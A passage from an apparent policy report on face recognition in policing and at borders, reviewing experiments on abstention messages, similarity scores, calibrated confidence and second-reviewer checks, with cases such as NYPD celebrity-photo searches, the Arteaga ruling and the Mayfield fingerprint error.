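Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both groups initially took the advice about equally often. Acceptance later fell from 57 to 41 per cent in the group that always received advice, but rose slightly, from 61 to 67 per cent, in the group where the adviser sometimes abstained. Experts in the abstention group also found the task less mentally demanding, but the lower demand accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage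 points.

This could matter for experienced officers who have begun to ignore a system. But the advice was about credit cards and pensions and was withheld at random, so the result does not show how people would respond to a warning about bad inputs. The advice was also always sound, whereas officers who accepted more of a face recognition system's matches would also accept more false ones. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, which is a poor guide to how well they match faces.

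### What the operator has left to work with

In all of these experiments, people could still examine the case when the system gave no answer. An officer at a passport gate can do so too, by comparing the traveller with the passport photo without help, asking questions, or taking another picture.

In a database search, by contrast, withholding the candidates leaves the analyst with one poor picture and no face to compare it with, since nobody can look through ten million photographs by eye. The analyst then has to look for a better frame, a witness or a number plate, and none of the experiments measured how well people do that.

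A guard watching a live watchlist camera may not notice when the system abstains, because a face too blurred to compare produces no alert, and neither does a face that isn't on the list. A notice for every blurred face would overwhelm the guard, so a running count is more practical, such as "in the past hour, one face in five was too blurred to compare". The guard could then move the camera, or at least rely less on the absence of alerts.

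When a system withholds its candidates, it should probably hide the whole list. Bondi and colleagues' participants lost most of the benefit of the deferral notice when they also saw the prediction, and a "show anyway" button would recreate that condition for anyone who clicked it. Hiding six of eight candidates might be even worse. The clinicians' results raise the possibility that an analyst would pay too much attention to the remaining two, or treat the hidden six as ruled out.

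If the warning depends only on the picture, the system can check the picture first and skip the search if the picture fails, so there is no list of results to leak. A check on whether the person is likely to be in the gallery needs the search results, so the list exists and the agency has to decide who may open it. The agency could limit access to a reviewer who makes a blind second comparison.

### Wording the message

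"No result" can mean that the search found nobody, that the system withheld what it found, or that it never searched. An operator who assumes the search found nobody will believe that the person is not on file, even if the system withheld a result or never ran the search. The table lists some alternatives to "No result".

| What happened | Easily misread | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| The picture failed a check, so the system did not search | "No result" | "Not searched: lower face covered. This person may be in the database. Try another frame." |
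| The system searched but withheld the candidates | "No match" | "Candidates withheld: picture too blurred for a reliable search. This neither identifies nor clears anyone." |
| The system searched a usable picture and nobody reached the threshold | "Not in database" | "Search completed: nobody reached the threshold. The system can miss people who are on file." |
| A passport gate could not compare the faces | "Rejected" | "Not checked: glare on the face. Compare the traveller with the passport." |

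The wording in the last column is a suggestion based on these experiments, and an agency should try it on its own staff. Each message gives the reason and any obvious next step. The notices in the experiments gave no reason, so it is unclear whether a reason improves decisions or only makes the message easier to act on.

Every clinician in the hospital study passed the comprehension check by picking the correct meaning of the notice from a list, but many may still have treated the notice as a "no". Systems therefore should not rely on a definition that staff read once. A better test would give staff a withheld result, ask what they would write in the case file, and count the message as a failure if some write "not on file".

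### The cost in lost leads

Investigators' strongest objection is that a poor picture may be all they have. Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say* reports that many officers say facial recognition solves murders, rapes and subway attacks that would otherwise have gone cold.

In the worked example, the sensitive setting withholds 59 wrong answers and 611 right ones, or about ten right answers for each mistake prevented. The quieter setting withholds 37 wrong answers and 181 right ones, or about five for each mistake. A stricter cut-off withholds fewer right answers per mistake prevented but lets more mistakes through.

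Those right answers are worth more to a detective with no other evidence than at a gate, where withholding an answer only makes the traveller wait for an officer. But a candidate from a very poor picture is weaker evidence than the same candidate from a clear one, and following it up takes time and can put an innocent person under suspicion. The counts above give all right answers the same weight. They also give a missed thief the same weight as a wrongful arrest, which few people would accept.

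An agency could limit the loss by withholding answers only where a wrong one would do the most harm and the operator has another way to decide. For searches where the operator has no other way, the agency might show the candidates with a warning or require a further check, although each of these measures also has to be shown to work in tests.

### Trying again with another picture

When a face recognition system gives no answer, operators may change the picture they submit until they get one. Choosing a better frame is sensible, but altering the face or substituting someone else's is dangerous. New York detectives, for example, submitted a photo of Woody Harrelson in place of a suspect's.

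*Garbage In, Garbage Out*, by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, describes another search in which the New York police used a photograph of a New York Knicks player to look for a man wanted for assault in Brooklyn. Vice's *Police Are Feeding Celebrity Photos into Facial Recognition Software to Solve Crimes* lists subtler edits described in a police presentation, including replacing an open mouth with a closed one and copying one area of the face over another. Some agencies have also used 3D modelling to fill in parts of a face that the camera did not capture. The New York police did not dispute the report's facts, but said they had used the technology responsibly and were reviewing their procedures.

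Such edits can defeat the check that caused the system to abstain. A face with an invented mouth no longer looks covered, and a celebrity portrait is sharp and well lit, so the quality score rises even though the picture shows less of the suspect or, in the case of the portrait, none of him.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false match, much as a larger gallery does. If one search for someone who is not in the gallery has a 10 per cent chance of returning a candidate above the threshold, five independent searches have a 41 per cent chance of returning at least one. Edited versions of one picture are not independent, so the real figure would be between 10 and 41 per cent. If the officer reports only the attempt that returned a candidate, nobody else can take the other attempts into account.

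A New Jersey robbery case shows how hard it can be to judge a second attempt. In November 2019 a man wearing a hat robbed a shop in West New York, and detectives sent a surveillance still to a state intelligence centre. According to *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appellate decision, an investigator there found no matches but offered to search again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all of the footage to the New York police, who took their own still and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

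Two employees then picked Arteaga from sets of photographs. One was the manager, who was absent during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber on an earlier visit. The court ruled on what the prosecution had to disclose about the search and did not decide whether Arteaga was the robber.

The first reply, "no matches", could have meant two things. EPIC, a privacy group that supported Arteaga's appeal, describes the first picture as poor-quality in *NJ court says defendant entitled to detailed discovery* (2023), so the system may have missed someone on file. But Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that Arteaga's photograph was in the New York system because of earlier convictions. If New Jersey's database did not contain him, "no matches" was correct and a better picture would not have changed the result. The detectives would have known whether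 to look for a better frame or another database if the reply had distinguished "picture too poor" from "nobody reached the threshold".

Going back to the footage was reasonable, but a ban on second searches would have prevented it. A system can allow new frames and simple crops while blocking pictures with added or replaced features. It should run its quality check on the original file, keep every version, and show the number of earlier attempts beside any candidate it returns. These controls work only within one system, so when officers send a case to another agency, they should send the failed result with the footage.

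## Showing scores and uncertainty

A system can show a doubtful answer with some sign of how far to trust it, instead of withholding it. Many police face recognition systems already display a score, but it usually measures how similar two faces are. People can easily mistake it for the probability that the match is correct, as with the "93% match" in the Dillon case.

### What operators see now

An FBI face search returns a ranked list of 20 photographs unless the police force chooses another number from two to 50. According to the U.S. Departments of Homeland Security and Justice's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), the search always returns candidates, even if the person is not on file. Every result comes with a caution that the photographs are only investigative leads, so an officer can't use the caution to decide which searches to doubt.

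Italy's police system, SARI, searches more than 10 million images and returns 50 faces, each with a similarity percentage. Operators can view four or eight faces at a time and click on one to see it beside the probe. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore et al., 2026) reports that police officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. In New York, trained investigators compare the software's possible matches with the probe by eye, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

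Some live systems in the UK disregard scores below 0.6, but practice differs between police forces, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. A passport gate turns its score into a match or mismatch.

The American report, which the government has since archived, advises police forces to weigh the benefits and risks of showing scores. Its options include an unranked list, a ranked list with scores and a caution, and scores hidden by default. If only one candidate passes the threshold, it recommends a message to stop the operator from assuming the match is true. It doesn't say which display leads to better decisions.

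### Three ways to express doubt

A system that has found a possible match in a blurred picture could show its doubt in any of these ways.

| Display | Example | Tests in which the system was sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | "Similarity 0.71" | Several, with faces |
| Calibrated probability | "Matches like this are right 6 times in 10" | Some, but on other tasks |
| Warning that names the defect | "Face blurred and turned away" | None of the experiments below |

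A raw score is the easiest to display because the software has already calculated it. To turn it into a probability, a developer needs the *prior odds*, which are the odds of a true match before anyone sees the score. The developer also needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that score is among pairs of the same person than among pairs of strangers. Then

odds of a true match = prior odds × likelihood ratio

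Suppose a score is 1,000 times more common when two images show the same person than when they show different people, which is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. At a passport gate where 999 travellers in 1,000 are genuine, the score raises the odds that a traveller is genuine from 999 to 1 to 999,000 to 1. If a passer-by has only a one in 10,000 chance of being a particular wanted man, the same score gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9 per cent. If the picture is blurred and the likelihood ratio is only 20, that probability falls to 0.2 per cent.

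A developer who used the ratio for clear pictures would show 9 per cent when the right figure was 0.2 per cent. Showing a raw score avoids this mistake but leaves the whole calculation to the operator, who rarely has the numbers to do it.

The percentages in SARI can't be probabilities of this kind. If the 50 faces belong to 50 different people, at most one of them is the right person, so the true probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent, but 50 similarity percentages can easily add up to thousands.

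### A score beside a pair of faces

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, compared a score with a verdict. They showed people in London 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. Participants judged each pair alone, then again with help from a real face recognition system. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that about 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on earlier faces.

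Both displays improved accuracy moderately and raised sensitivity by almost the same amount. However, people who saw plain verdicts were more inclined to say "match", so they made more mistakes on mismatched pairs. This shift appeared within the first quarter of the task, but was much more gradual in the group that saw scores.

Seeing the scores also made people less sure of a verdict whose score was close to the threshold than of one whose score was far from it. Plain verdicts changed people's confidence by about the same amount on every pair.

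The two groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other, so differences between the volunteers may explain part of the result. A third group, of 111 people, judged the same faces without any system. They were about as ready to say "match" as the people who saw plain verdicts. The habit of saying "match" may therefore come from seeing pairs that nearly all match, rather than from the plain verdicts, and the scores may have weakened it.

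The system made no mistakes on these faces, so anyone who copied all its verdicts would have scored 100 per cent, but nobody did. Caution about borderline scores is useful if borderline verdicts are often wrong, but here it could only make people less accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether scores help people catch the system's errors.

Carragher and Hancock's system did make errors, and adding a score to its verdicts did not significantly change accuracy. Mueller and colleagues point out that those errors were on the pairs closest to the threshold, where a score should be most useful. They suggest that an effect might have appeared if participants had rated their confidence instead of only answering "same" or "different". But an officer eventually has to stop a traveller or let them through, so an effect on confidence alone would have limited use.

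Two experiments in a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), were no more encouraging. Ng used *dissimilarity scores*, which are higher when two faces are less alike. In a pilot study, 32 students judged 40 pairs of faces, and half of the students saw the scores without a verdict. The algorithm was weak, with an AUROC of 74 per cent.

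Students who saw the system's scores were right on 60 per cent of different-person pairs and 65 per cent of same-person pairs. Those who saw no scores were right on about 68 per cent of both. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Ng reports a significant fall in sensitivity, but the analysis appears to count each student twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

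The second experiment had 36 participants, and nearly all of its pairs were true matches. Ng wrongly labelled half of these matches "different". When the label was wrong, participants were right 55 per cent of the time if they also saw a score and 57 per cent if they did not. The scores did not significantly change how much participants trusted the labels either.

This was a hard test for the scores because Ng put the wrong labels on the true matches with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the scores tended to support those labels. A score can expose an error only if wrong answers have noticeably weaker scores than right ones, and a buyer can check this on a sample of the system's mistakes. Ng also left the different-person pairs out of the analysis, so the result does not cover the false matches that can lead to wrongful arrests.

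### Percentages on a list of candidates

Naser and colleagues modelled their experiment on SARI. They recruited 180 people untrained in comparing faces, who studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. Each person went through ten lists, five of them without the face. Depending on their group, they saw the faces in a grid, four at a time or one at a time. The lists came without percentages, with percentages, or with percentages and an instruction to ignore them.

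The table shows how often people picked a face from a list that did not contain the right one. Each figure comes from a group of 20.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages shown | Percentages shown, "ignore them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Across all the layouts, the percentages had no statistically significant effect. They seemed harmful when people saw one face at a time, especially if people were told to ignore them, but in the grid, the group told to ignore them made the fewest wrong picks. This pattern may be due to chance, because the test of whether the percentages' effect depended on the layout was not significant (p = 0.080). The rise from 24 to 52 per cent is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the largest of nine differences between groups with the same layout in a small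 study.

The layout had a clearer effect. People made wrong picks on 28 per cent of these lists with the grid, compared with 41 per cent when they saw four faces at a time. SARI lets operators choose between similar layouts, so the Italian police could easily make the grid the default, although they should test it on their own staff first.

People could click on a candidate to see it beside the face they had studied. When faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages did this about 47 times, compared with about 27 times in each of the other two groups. The extra checking did not make them more accurate. Naser and colleagues suggest that the effort of ignoring the numbers led people to use poor strategies. These people may instead have been less sure, so they checked more and still chose badly.

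These volunteers had to remember the face between comparisons, while police operators can usually keep the probe in view, so the exact rates are a poor guide to police work. Still, the experiment doesn't support showing officers a number and telling them to ignore it. Hiding the number is simpler and doesn't depend on officers' self-control.

### Probabilities that match the system's accuracy

A calibrated probability should be easier to use than a score because it matches how often such answers are right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested one on a task without faces. They gave 72 online workers details from a US census, such as a person's age and job, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, the workers could keep their answer or use a model's prediction. Half of them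 saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

When the model's confidence was above 80 per cent, workers who saw this message chose the model's prediction more often than workers who did not. When its confidence was below 60 per cent, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. Workers without the message relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence.

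Even so, the message did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the same cases were difficult for both the workers and the model. Most workers already agreed with the model when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low. Overall, the workers were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, and the model 75 per cent.

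A low probability therefore helps only if the operator has something better to fall back on. Let p be the system's chance of being right about a case and h the operator's chance of being right without it. Setting the system's answer aside improves accuracy only if

h > p

If the screen shows "6 in 10" and an officer judges such faces correctly 55 per cent of the time, the officer would do better to follow the system or look for other evidence, such as a record of where the suspect was.

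In face recognition, h probably depends on the type of error. People tend to miss the same true matches as the software, but they are much better at rejecting pairs of different people, at least when they see no label. A low probability might therefore help officers reject false matches more than it helps them find missed ones. That would be valuable in police searches, but it needs to be tested with labels on the screen.

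*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more positive result from a study of meal planning for people with diabetes. The study tested six kinds of support with 18 people each, and accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence. But everyone answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the extra support, so some of the gain may have come from having another chance to think.

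In the same study, when the AI was wrong, people who had first given the right answer abandoned it 46 per cent of the time. A confidence display would need to reduce that rate, but the figure combines all six groups, so it does not show whether seeing the AI's confidence helped people resist its mistakes.

The strongest result in favour of showing confidence comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable it was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. According to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

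Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

This last advantage may not carry over to face recognition. The pilots could tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response was working, but an officer who accepts a false match may see no sign of the mistake until after an arrest.

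### Learning to correct misleading confidence

Stated confidence is often too high on unfamiliar inputs, so it matters whether operators can learn to correct for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 answers from an AI, each with a stated confidence. The AI's task was to say which colour of dot was most common, but each colour had the same number of dots, so participants had only the stated confidence to go on. They judged whether each answer was right and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time.

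| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first ten answers | Correct judgements, last ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low overall | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct confidence that was consistently too high or too low, but found reversed confidence much harder to correct. In the reversed-confidence group, 44 per cent of people still got no more than 60 per cent of their last 20 answers right, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

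Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret stated confidence with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence the AI states and v is the chance that the person gives it of being right. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b was about 0.6, so people treated a stated 50 per cent as about 65 per cent. After 50 answers from the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and they treated the same figure as about 13 per cent.

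After each answer, b changes by

α × (g − v)

where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is how fast the person learns. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90 per cent and turns out to be wrong. A typical newcomer would have given it an 89 per cent chance of being right. With the average α for mistakes in that group, 0.46, b falls by 0.41, and the newcomer will treat the next "50 per cent" as about 55 per cent instead of 65. A similar rule changes w.

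Without g, neither number can change. A detective who never finds out whether a match was right can't learn to correct the system's confidence this way, however many searches they run.

Errors may also be too rare for officers to learn from. If alerts are right 99.5 per cent of the time, as in London in 2024–25, an officer has about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no false alert among the first 50. Practice sessions with known answers could give officers the missing feedback, if they include the kinds of picture on which the system fails.

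No single rule for reading confidence scores works for every input, even for a well-trained operator. An operator who has rightly learned to trust high scores would still be fooled by the printed glasses that made a network confidently name the wrong person, unless the display separately showed that the input was unusual.

### Graded alarms and coloured borders

A system can also show uncertainty in words or colours. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two kinds of alarm in a simulated security check of subway passengers' bags. The plain alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the system's confidence was lower.

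Eighteen graduate students each judged 100 images with each alarm, and 30 per cent of the images contained a forbidden item. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for six of the students, 80 per cent for another six and 90 per cent for the rest.

Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms at 70 or 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, however, it was 1.87 with the graded alarm and about 2.8 with the plain one. The system alone had a sensitivity of 2.56, so students with the graded alarm did worse than if they had simply followed the system's advice.

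The extra messages were informative. At this level, the expected share of bags with a forbidden item was 89 per cent for "Danger", 43 per cent for "Warning", 22 per cent for "Possible safe" and 2 per cent for "Safe". Only about 16 images in 100 got one of the two less certain messages, "Warning" or "Possible safe". A student who followed the confident messages and tossed a coin for those 16 would have had a sensitivity of about 2.4.

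Confusion over the less certain messages therefore can't fully explain the low score. The students must also have overruled many of the more certain ones, perhaps because the graded alarm made them doubt the whole system. But only six students were at this level, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. The result is too weak to rule out using graded alarms, but it is a reason to test them before adding more levels of uncertainty to a display.

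*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a 2025 conference paper by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, came closer to testing a warning about out-of-distribution inputs. In the study, 130 online participants supervised a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In each round, they had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, five of which the model had got wrong. A green border meant the model was at least 80 per cent confident, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. For half of the participants, the five misclassified pictures showed cats and dogs, while for the rest they showed squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not learned to recognise.

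All the errors had yellow borders. People corrected an average of 4.57 out of five errors when the errors were cats and dogs, but 4.25 when they were other animals. They were slightly faster with the other animals and felt they better understood how the model worked. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent because the model correctly flagged all its errors on the unfamiliar animals, but they say such a small difference could also be due to chance.

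Every participant saw the borders, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The borders were also far more reliable than a realistic warning, since they marked every error. At the sensitive setting in the worked example, one bad image in ten gets no warning and about three-quarters of the warnings are false. Even with such reliable borders, many participants still checked the pictures with green ones, and some said that having to check defeated the purpose of having the model.

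### Naming the defect

A message such as "face blurred and turned away" gives the operator a reason for the doubt, unlike a yellow border or a score of "6 in 10". None of these experiments tested such a message, so its effect on wrong answers is unknown.

Labels swayed Barragan and colleagues' volunteers more when they could see that a face was masked, so naming a visible defect may not be enough. A more useful message might add how the defect affects the system's accuracy, for example: "Lower face covered. In tests on faces like this, the top candidate was wrong 4 times in 10." An agency would first have to measure the error rate on covered faces in searches like its own. Without that figure, it should tell operators that the system's accuracy on such faces is unknown.

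The designer also has to decide whether the message should describe the problem (a status display) or tell the operator what to do (a command display). *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier study of pilots and icing, compared nine pilots with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with no aid. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

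The same could happen when a detector wrongly flags a good picture. An officer who obeys the message "reject this candidate" may lose the right person, while one who obeys "try another frame" loses only a few minutes. The safest instruction is therefore to gather more evidence, and the operator should still make the decision about the candidate.

A system can also show a message about the picture without a score. For a covered face, an agency could hide the similarity percentage by default and show the name of the defect instead. An auditor could still find the score in the search record, but the officer would not see a precise number that nobody had tested on covered faces.

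## Forcing a second check before anyone acts

An operator in a hurry can ignore a message to gather more evidence. Forced escalation removes that option by blocking the next step until someone makes a further check. The software can hide its result until the operator has recorded their own judgment. An agency can require a second person to agree with a facial recognition match, or forbid an arrest until detectives have evidence that doesn't come from the suspect's face.

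All of these take time, and they prevent mistakes only if the check can come out differently from the answer it is checking.

### When two checks count as two

The operator in the earlier signal detection example, working alone, said "match" to 80 per cent of true pairs and 20 per cent of false ones. Suppose a second, equally skilled reviewer must agree before anyone acts. The chance that both accept a false match is

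P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first was wrong)

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the last term is still 20 per cent and the result is 4 per cent. If the second reviewer knows the first answer and tends to defer to it, the last term is much higher. The bottom row of the table assumes that, of the matches the first reviewer accepted, this second reviewer approves 80 per cent of the false ones and 95 per cent of the true ones.

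| Who must say "match" | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 64% | 4% | 2.11 |
| Two reviewers, the second influenced by the first | 76% | 16% | 1.70 |

Independent review loses some true matches but is much better at telling true pairs from false ones. With the influenced reviewer, the agency pays two people but gets almost the same sensitivity as with one.

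Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same errors, because they look at the same two pictures. Suppose there are 100 false candidates. Ten are such close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts them 80 per cent of the time, and each reviewer accepts the other 90 only 5 per cent of the time. One reviewer would accept about 12 or 13 of the 100. Two reviewers would both accept between six and seven, nearly all of them close lookalikes, whereas they would both accept fewer than two if their errors were independent across the whole set. Adding a third reviewer would still leave about five accepted by all three.

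Evidence from outside the pictures can catch these cases, because resembling the thief doesn't make a stranger any more likely to have been in the shop.

### Making the operator answer first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, interface designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting a machine's answer. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that immediately showed the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

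Accepting fewer wrong suggestions is useful only if people don't also reject more right ones. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may become attached to an answer they have written down, so a system that uses this design should not rely on the operator to request a second opinion.

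In the earlier face experiments on time pressure and on hard pairs, people had to answer before seeing the verdict, and wrong verdicts still misled them. Neither included a group that saw the verdict from the start, so they can't show whether answering first reduced the harm. They do show that answering first isn't enough when the operator is unsure.

The recorded first answer may be more useful if the operator can't revise it. The system could compare that answer with its own verdict and send any disagreement to someone else. An auditor would also have a record of what the operator thought before the software could influence them.

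Showing a reviewer more of the software's output is a weaker safeguard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions where the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, covering subjects such as general knowledge, long documents and signs of deception. On the 122 test questions, people working alone were right 28.4 per cent of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3 per cent of the time, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent.

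Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The set of questions was too small to rule out a modest benefit on the model's errors, and none involved matching faces. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a second reviewer to catch a mistake by choosing between the software's top two candidates, both of whom may be the wrong person.

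### Paying people to check

People may accept a machine's answer because checking it isn't worth the effort to them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set this out as a calculation. A person who cares only about their own reward will accept the answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, P_H is the person's chance of being right if they work it out themselves, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

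Suppose a reviewer would be right 80 per cent of the time after a careful look, and the software is right 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1, and the effort of a careful look feels like losing 25p. The reviewer gains by accepting the software's answer without looking if its accuracy is above 0.80 − 0.25/2, or 67.5 per cent. The software exceeds that limit, so the reviewer accepts its answer even though their own would be more likely to be right. If a wrong answer cost £4, the limit would be 75 per cent and the reviewer would do better to look.

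To test a remedy, the researchers recruited 180 people in the United States and gave each five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs of objects. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group was paid only for right answers. Another earned a bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves, and a third earned a larger bonus for doing so, only on images where the AI was unsure.

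| Payment | AI's answer accepted without trying | Final answers that were right | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people tried for themselves, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations, and two groups of 60 people would often differ by that much by chance. The gain was larger on images that people usually judge better than the AI, from 50 to 57 per cent, but even that is not conclusive with groups of this size.

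The bonus on every image also seems to have encouraged people to solve images without really checking the AI's answer. They chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer 45 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the group without a bonus. Some may have reached the same answer themselves, but others wrote that, to collect the money, they had solved images where they already agreed with the AI.

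Few police forces or border agencies could pay such bonuses, since they often don't learn who was right. The calculation still applies to a supervisor who signs off matches. If supervisors get the same pay and the same blame whether or not they open the pictures, they are rewarded only for signing and gain nothing from the checking that the rule requires.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

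Fingerprint work provides some of the best evidence on *blind review*, in which a second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose true source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.1 per cent of the pairs from different people and missed 7.5 per cent of the true matches. A second examiner working independently would have caught all of the false matches and most of the missed ones, though the result for false matches is weaker evidence because there were only a handful of them.

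Review has failed badly when the reviewers knew the first examiner's conclusion. In 2004, an FBI computer search for a fingerprint linked to the Madrid train bombings listed Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, among the possible matches. An examiner declared a match, and two colleagues who knew of that conclusion confirmed it. A court-appointed expert later agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, which is more likely when a computer searches a huge database for the closest print. Face searches produce lookalikes in the same way.

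Combining separate judgements improves face comparison too. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues at NIST and several universities compared forensic face examiners, untrained students and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Each person rated the pairs independently. Averaging several examiners' ratings made the results more accurate, and averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners'. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's answer, whereas operators usually read the software's result first, which makes their judgement less independent of it.

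Combining people's judgments also improves accuracy on tasks that don't involve faces. On Xu and colleagues' full set of test questions, individuals working without help were right 43.5 per cent of the time, and majority votes were right 49.9 per cent.

An agency could make a second face review blind by giving the second examiner the original probe image and the candidate list in random order, without scores, ranks or the first examiner's choice. The second examiner should be able to answer "none of these", and a third person should compare the two answers. If both examiners choose the same face from 20 candidates, this is stronger evidence than the second examiner approving a face the first has already chosen. It still isn't proof, because two careful people may well pick the same lookalike when the person in the probe image isn't on the list.

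### How a lineup repeats the software's error

Police often treat a witness as the independent check. After a face search, the witness can repeat the software's mistake in good faith:

1. The software searches a large gallery for the faces most similar to the one in the footage. If the culprit isn't on file, it finds innocent people who look like him.
2. A detective picks one of them and puts his photograph in a lineup with several *fillers*, people known to be innocent.
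3. The detective has usually chosen the fillers to fit a general description, such as age, build and hair. The software chose the suspect because his face closely resembles the culprit's.
4. The witness looks for the face most like the one they remember, and the suspect's is the closest.
5. The detective now counts two pieces of evidence, a computer match and an eyewitness. Both rest on the same resemblance.

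The value of an identification depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose, using invented rates, that they pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. They might pick an innocent suspect 8 per cent of the time if police found him through something unrelated to his looks, such as a phone record, but 45 per cent of the time if software picked him as a lookalike. In the earlier example of a ten-million gallery, a candidate above the threshold had a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being the right person. A witness's choice would raise that chance to 27 per cent at the ordinary rate for innocent suspects, but only to about 6 per cent at the rate for lookalikes.

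Lauren Yu and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States by spring 2026 and attribute at least seven of them to lineups contaminated in this way. The ACLU argues in Dillon's complaint that his lineup was another example of the method. In a brief in another case, the ACLU (2024) called an identification based only on a face search "inherently suggestive". These are an advocate's conclusions, but the reasoning follows directly from how a search selects its candidates.

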